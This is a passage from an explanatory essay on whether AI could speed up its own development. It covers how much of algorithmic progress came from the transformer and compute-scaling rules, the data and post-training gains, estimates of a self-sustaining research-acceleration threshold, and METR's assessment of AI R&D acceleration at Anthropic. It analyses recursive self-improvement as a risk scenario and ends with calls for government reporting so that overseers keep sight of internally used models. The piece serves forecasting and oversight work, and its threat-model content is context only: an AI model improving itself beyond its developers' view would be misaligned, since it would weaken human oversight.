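| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 times |
| A different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 times |

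The complete modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach this error. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from four changes made after 2017. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55, but together they made the transformer only 1.33 times as efficient. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined gain of 2.7 times for these four changes.

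Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old and new parts work badly together. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage.

Measuring by removal can have this effect even when the parts do not clash. In the earlier example, a project split equally between coding and experiments runs ten times as fast once both parts do. Multiplying the gains from speeding up each part alone gave only 3.3. Removing either speedup once both are in place makes the project 5.5 times slower, and multiplying the two slowdowns gives about 30.

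The product of gains measured by removal can therefore be far above the real limit in the convergence argument. In the comparison with the LSTM, the combined gain was about two thirds of the predicted one on a logarithmic scale. If five speedups of 1.2 times fell short by the same proportion, they would make research 1.84 times as fast instead of 2.49. The combined speedup from an endless list could still grow without limit, even if each item made research only 1.13 times as fast instead of 1.2.

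The experiments left out some improvements that are hard to test in small models. Gundlach and colleagues use other studies to estimate gains of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each word), 3 times from better data and 1.6 times from better splitting of text into fragments. Including these brings the total gain to about 76 times, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

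### A gap that widens with compute

To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and recorded the lowest error for each amount of compute. The results closely followed the equation

L − 1.9 = k / C^s

- L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next word fragment.
- 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable.
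- C is the number of operations in training.
- k and s are constants for each architecture. A higher s means that extra compute helps more.

The modern transformer had an s of 0.093 and the LSTM had an s of 0.067, so an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. This is why the gap widened from 7.9 times at a target loss of 5.3 to 29 times at the harder target of 4.4. The extrapolated gap at 2017 training budgets is about 77 times.

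An early transformer without the four later changes had an s of 0.089, close to the modern value. Those changes therefore behaved much like constant-factor speedups.

The other large scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for allocating compute. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. A rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put most extra compute into model size, so ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 instead multiplies both by about 3.2.

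Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from switching rules. The gain is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations and 3.7-fold at 1.3×10²², their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At 10²⁴ operations, the same formula gives a gain of about 18-fold. The calculation assumes that developers had been following the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

Putting these results together gives an estimate of the total gain at 2023 budgets:

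| Source of gain | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Switch to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Constant-factor gains, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, which supports the view that new methods matter more than accumulated tweaks. However, the reconstructed total falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5.

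The share of scale-dependent gains may be even larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the benefit of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, citing one estimate of a 7-fold benefit at 10²² operations and another of a 20-fold benefit at 10²⁰. In earlier experiments, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the improvements the researchers expected to depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale they tested.

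These figures all count operations, so they leave out speedups that let a chip do more operations per second. A faster kernel like AlphaEvolve's would count as extra compute. The 88% therefore measures how much new methods mattered compared with tweaks to those methods, but not with every kind of constant-factor speedup.

### The same gains on fixed compute

When compute is fixed, a scale-dependent gain has a single finite value. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of rising compute budgets, but 155-fold at a constant budget of 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer, so a laboratory that already had transformers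 and kept its budget at 10¹⁸ operations would have seen far less progress.

In the convergence argument, the transformer counts as one very large factor. Faster kernels could still let the same chips perform more operations in a training run. But a series of speedups whose combined gain cannot exceed 2.49-fold would increase the transformer's advantage over the LSTM only about 1.4-fold. Further growth in that advantage would need more compute or another new method.

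Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what this could mean for a software intelligence explosion. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that

capability = T × (the smaller of A and T).

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 200 then raises capability to 40,000.

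They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because researchers may have found methods that work at large scale only because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much they would find.

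Forethought adds that each level of compute may make new methods worth using, and that researchers have had little time to explore methods that work only with the largest amounts of compute now available. A loop that started with far more compute than past researchers had could therefore find gains that are absent from the historical record. These gains would help a loop with a fixed supply of chips until it ran out of unexplored methods.

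Compute also appears to have driven most of the recent improvement in the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed how 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 scored on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Algorithmic progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the training compute of the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold. The paper attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute.

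For small models, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varied widely between developers and between models from the same company. Software progress was therefore substantial, but the best models improved mainly through more compute, which a self-improvement loop on fixed chips would not have. This evidence is not fully independent, since Thompson also co-wrote the 22,000-fold estimate and the paper by Gundlach and colleagues.

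### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained with roughly 2×10¹⁷ operations. Applying the fitted curves to 2023 budgets means extrapolating by a factor of about 65,000. Varying the difference between the two values of s by up to 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860 times, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so their share is more certain than the total.

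The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 word fragments, and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. Suppose a series of mixture-of-experts transformers uses the same algorithm but more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2 if, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, this gain does not depend on scale. The comparison with the LSTM shows rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm has not changed, so estimates of the returns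 to research that rely on such comparisons can be too high.

### Better data and post-training

In its reply to Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI accepts that scale-dependent methods were important but doubts that they explain everything. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. If software efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold over that period, which seems too much for the design changes to explain. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the difference, a view it takes partly from Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from loosely filtered web pages to carefully selected text and text generated by other models.

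The closest thing to a replication is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, because losses depend on the text. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

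The small gain from recipes fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding, since every recipe in the study already used a transformer. The two gains also overlap. Multiplying them gives an improvement of about 44 times, but the improvement from 2019 to 2025 with both together was about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year.

Better data is a separate kind of gain from faster implementations and new architectures, and it may have its own limit. Most of the datasets are selected from the same web crawl, and Patel and Han describe choosing better parts of it as using up a finite stock. The benefit of better data may also shrink in larger models, which have room to learn from low-quality text too. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can extend the supply.

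They also caution against judging model research by efficiency alone. Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. Such a change might save no compute in a small model but still be essential for a large one.

None of these experiments covers post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model after its initial training on text. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. It cites an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute on science and mathematics tests. But developers publish too little about post-training compute to measure a reliable trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho,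 Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates progress from test scores, which can reflect some post-training gains, but it had too few suitable models to check whether the gains depended on scale.

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This was a new learning method for language models, and it brought a large benefit, as the transformer did. Forethought thinks this benefit probably depends on scale too, because a model that almost never succeeds leaves almost nothing to reinforce. However, Epoch AI notes that models improved considerably in the year before its February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that need ever more compute.

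## How strong the loop is now

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on how AI helps with its research, but most of them measure activity rather than the return to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, compares the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. According to gentic.news, Anthropic also found that the length of task AI can reliably complete now doubles every four months instead of every seven. But Favaro and Clark write "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor.

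The best-known figure, that engineers merge eight times as much code as before, is hard to convert into a gain in research output. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with this conclusion.

### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the return is large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

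Their condition is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

- Returns to research: the effect of research effort on software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues set this to 1, because efficiency, staff and chips for experiments have each grown about threefold a year.
- The effect of AI capability on research effort. They found almost no evidence on this, so they calculated how large it would have to be.
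- The effect of software efficiency on capability. They set this to 6.5, because the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They assume that better software helps as much as more compute.

By the last of these figures, raising the index by one point requires software that is e^(1/6.5), or 1.17, times as efficient. If returns to research are 1, that takes 1.17 times as much research effort. Progress therefore accelerates only if an AI that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 17%. Cunningham and colleagues give this threshold as 15% because they work in logarithms, and 1/6.5 is 0.15.

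### How they reached 9%

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual return from a staff survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point.

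That 9% is well below the threshold. Meeting it over the same 16 points would have taken an almost twelvefold rise in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

The calculation is fragile, though. It uses figures for two different models, with the fourfold figure coming from Mythos Preview and the 16 points from Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure is also an average of staff guesses, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that one of its forecasters puts the coding speedup at about 2. Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments. The table shows how much these choices affect the result.

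| Assumption | Rise in research effort per point |
|---|---|
| Fourfold rise over 16 points | 9% |
| Fourfold rise over 20 points | 7% |
| Twofold rise over 16 points | 4% |
| Fourfold rise in labour, which counts for half of research effort | 4% |
| Fourfold rise, all within the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% |

Only the last row is above the threshold, and it may be the most relevant to the present, because an average over 16 points includes early models that helped very little. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

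The threshold itself is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. If research effort grows threefold a year in each case, they imply:

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Returns to research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training at small scale) | 0.37 | 52% |
| 2.5 times (initial training at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 20% |
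| 3 times (the value they used) | 1 | 17% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 14% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 8% |

With the tenfold estimate, a 9% return would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the increase may be weak evidence about total effort so far.

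Research spending gives another estimate of the return. If a company divides its research budget well, the share it spends on running AI shows how much a 1% increase in AI labour adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improving a model by one point helps about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it, in logarithmic terms. Even at 30%, the company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If it spent 10%, the return would be at most 3% per point. No company publishes this share, and the 15% to 30% estimate rests on work from 2023, before coding agents.

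### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access to one company's data. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and drew on about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

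The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

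METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

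In a document from August 2026, Anthropic gave a lower public estimate, saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

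### Why a doubled rate is not enough

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, as long as staff and chips keep growing. Suppose that this growth alone would raise Anthropic's index by 10 points a year, and that each point eventually adds another half point through better research. The 10 points add 5 more, those add 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 points a year. If staff and chips stopped growing, there would be no new 10 points each year to build on, and progress would slow.

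In general, if each point eventually brings h further points and h is below 1, the loop multiplies the pace by

1 / (1 − h).

Here h is the product of the three elasticities. A return of 9% per point gives an h of about 0.56, so the pace would eventually be 2.3 times what it would be without AI's help. METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds to an h of 0.47 if AI caused all the acceleration. The two results are therefore compatible, although the first appears to show a weak loop and the second a dramatic speedup. Even a speedup of 2.9, the top of METR's range, would imply an h of only 0.66.

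This formula assumes that h is constant and that the pace has settled. If h is already above 1, the pace could have doubled and still be on its way to tripling. One measurement is not enough to tell whether the pace has settled or is still rising. Burtsev, whose reproduction number plays the same role as h, therefore recommends estimating the feedback and the rising difficulty of research over several development cycles instead of relying on the slope of a test score.

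The growth of other inputs also makes it harder to tell how much of the speedup comes from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. One model that Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

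If AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. Without the extra compute, as in a loop on fixed hardware, it would be only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to below half. This does not conflict with METR's finding on training compute, since compute for experiments is a separate input.

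Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same report. Software is only one source of progress, alongside training compute, so for AI to double the overall pace, software would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would then have to be about 4 to 9 times as productive. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain it. Cotra therefore roughly estimates a tenfold gain in labour productivity at present, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

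If these reports are right, the return may have passed the threshold since April. Staff estimates rose from 4 to 12 in about half a year. A threefold rise in research effort meets the 17% threshold if the models improved by no more than about 7 points in that time. If labour counts for only half of research effort, the limit is about 3.6 points. However, the reports are informal and may not be comparable with the April survey. METR (2026) found such surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

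Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These forecasts may be right about automation, but fully automated research might not keep accelerating on fixed chips.

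### What agents change in a training run

Public experiments give a better view of what AI agents improve. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model. The agent edits the training code, runs it for five minutes and measures how well the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. It keeps the change if the result is better and otherwise discards it. Because the time is fixed, the agent can succeed by making the code faster or by making the model learn more from each step.

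Karpathy left an agent to tune nanochat, an open project for training small language models, for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. These changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a speedup of 1.12 times, or about 0.6% for each change it kept. A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, a further speedup of 1.09 times.

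Most of the changes Karpathy described from the first round adjusted the existing learning method, rather than replacing it or making the same computation run faster. The agent added a missing scaling factor to the attention step, introduced regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) where there had been none, and tuned the optimizer and the initial values of the parameters. These adjustments are still efficiency gains, and each presumably has a best setting.

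The second round sped up training less than the first, but two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would level off. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain was about three quarters of the first. If every gain were three quarters of the one before, training would never become more than about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. But gains in the proportions 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on would fit the two rounds equally well, and they would add up without limit.

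Autoresearch was also only part of a loop. It sped up the training of a small model, but a different model did the research, so the first round's speedup did not help the second round the way it would in a self-improving system.

In a related experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, METR compared how much agents and people speed up the NanoGPT speedrun for the same money. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point at which progress slowed is uncertain.

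This is evidence against one part of the indirect-acceleration objection. If agents stop finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending, making them cheaper to run brings those improvements sooner but adds few new ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from cheaper inference is currently weak. More capable agents might find more improvements before they stop, so the result does not rule out strong feedback from better models.

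The clearest examples inside companies are also mostly faster or more reliable implementations. AlphaEvolve's new tiling rule for Gemini left the learning method unchanged, and so do most of the changes Anthropic's models make when they speed up training code in its tests. According to gentic.news, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic, which in one example cut a type of error a thousandfold. Such fixes can save engineers a lot of time without making a model learn better. Anthropic's results on research decisions are closer to the search for new methods, but they show models choosing a better next step rather than discovering a method.

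Both a better architecture and a faster kernel that leaves time for more training can raise a capability index, so a rising index cannot show which kind of gain matters more.

### Measurements that would separate the positions

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to give a fixed research team a fixed number of chips, let each new model help develop the next, and measure how much each round speeds up research. The laboratory would also have to record whether each gain came from a faster implementation, an adjustment or a new learning method, and test the gain again on larger models.

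On the bounded-speedup view, gains from better implementations should shrink quickly enough that their total levels off, and larger gains should come only when someone finds a new method. If the indirect-acceleration objection is right, speedups should also shorten the wait for the next method. A laboratory could test this by giving all its teams the same chips but only some of them more efficient training code, then comparing how often each group finds methods that still help at larger scale. Because new methods are rare, the test would need many teams or a long time.

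A randomised trial could measure the elasticity missing from the calibration by giving teams the same chips, people and budget but different AI models. If the models were one point apart, a return of 9% would be hard to distinguish from the 17% threshold. If they were ten points apart, a 9% return would make the teams with the better model 2.4 times as productive, while a return at the threshold would make them 4.7 times as productive.

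Cunningham and colleagues also suggest cheaper measurements. Companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would help very little, a shortage of experiments would soon limit what extra AI labour could add. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and measure improvements in their algorithms at several scales. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on such indicators, because companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside can see what those models contribute.
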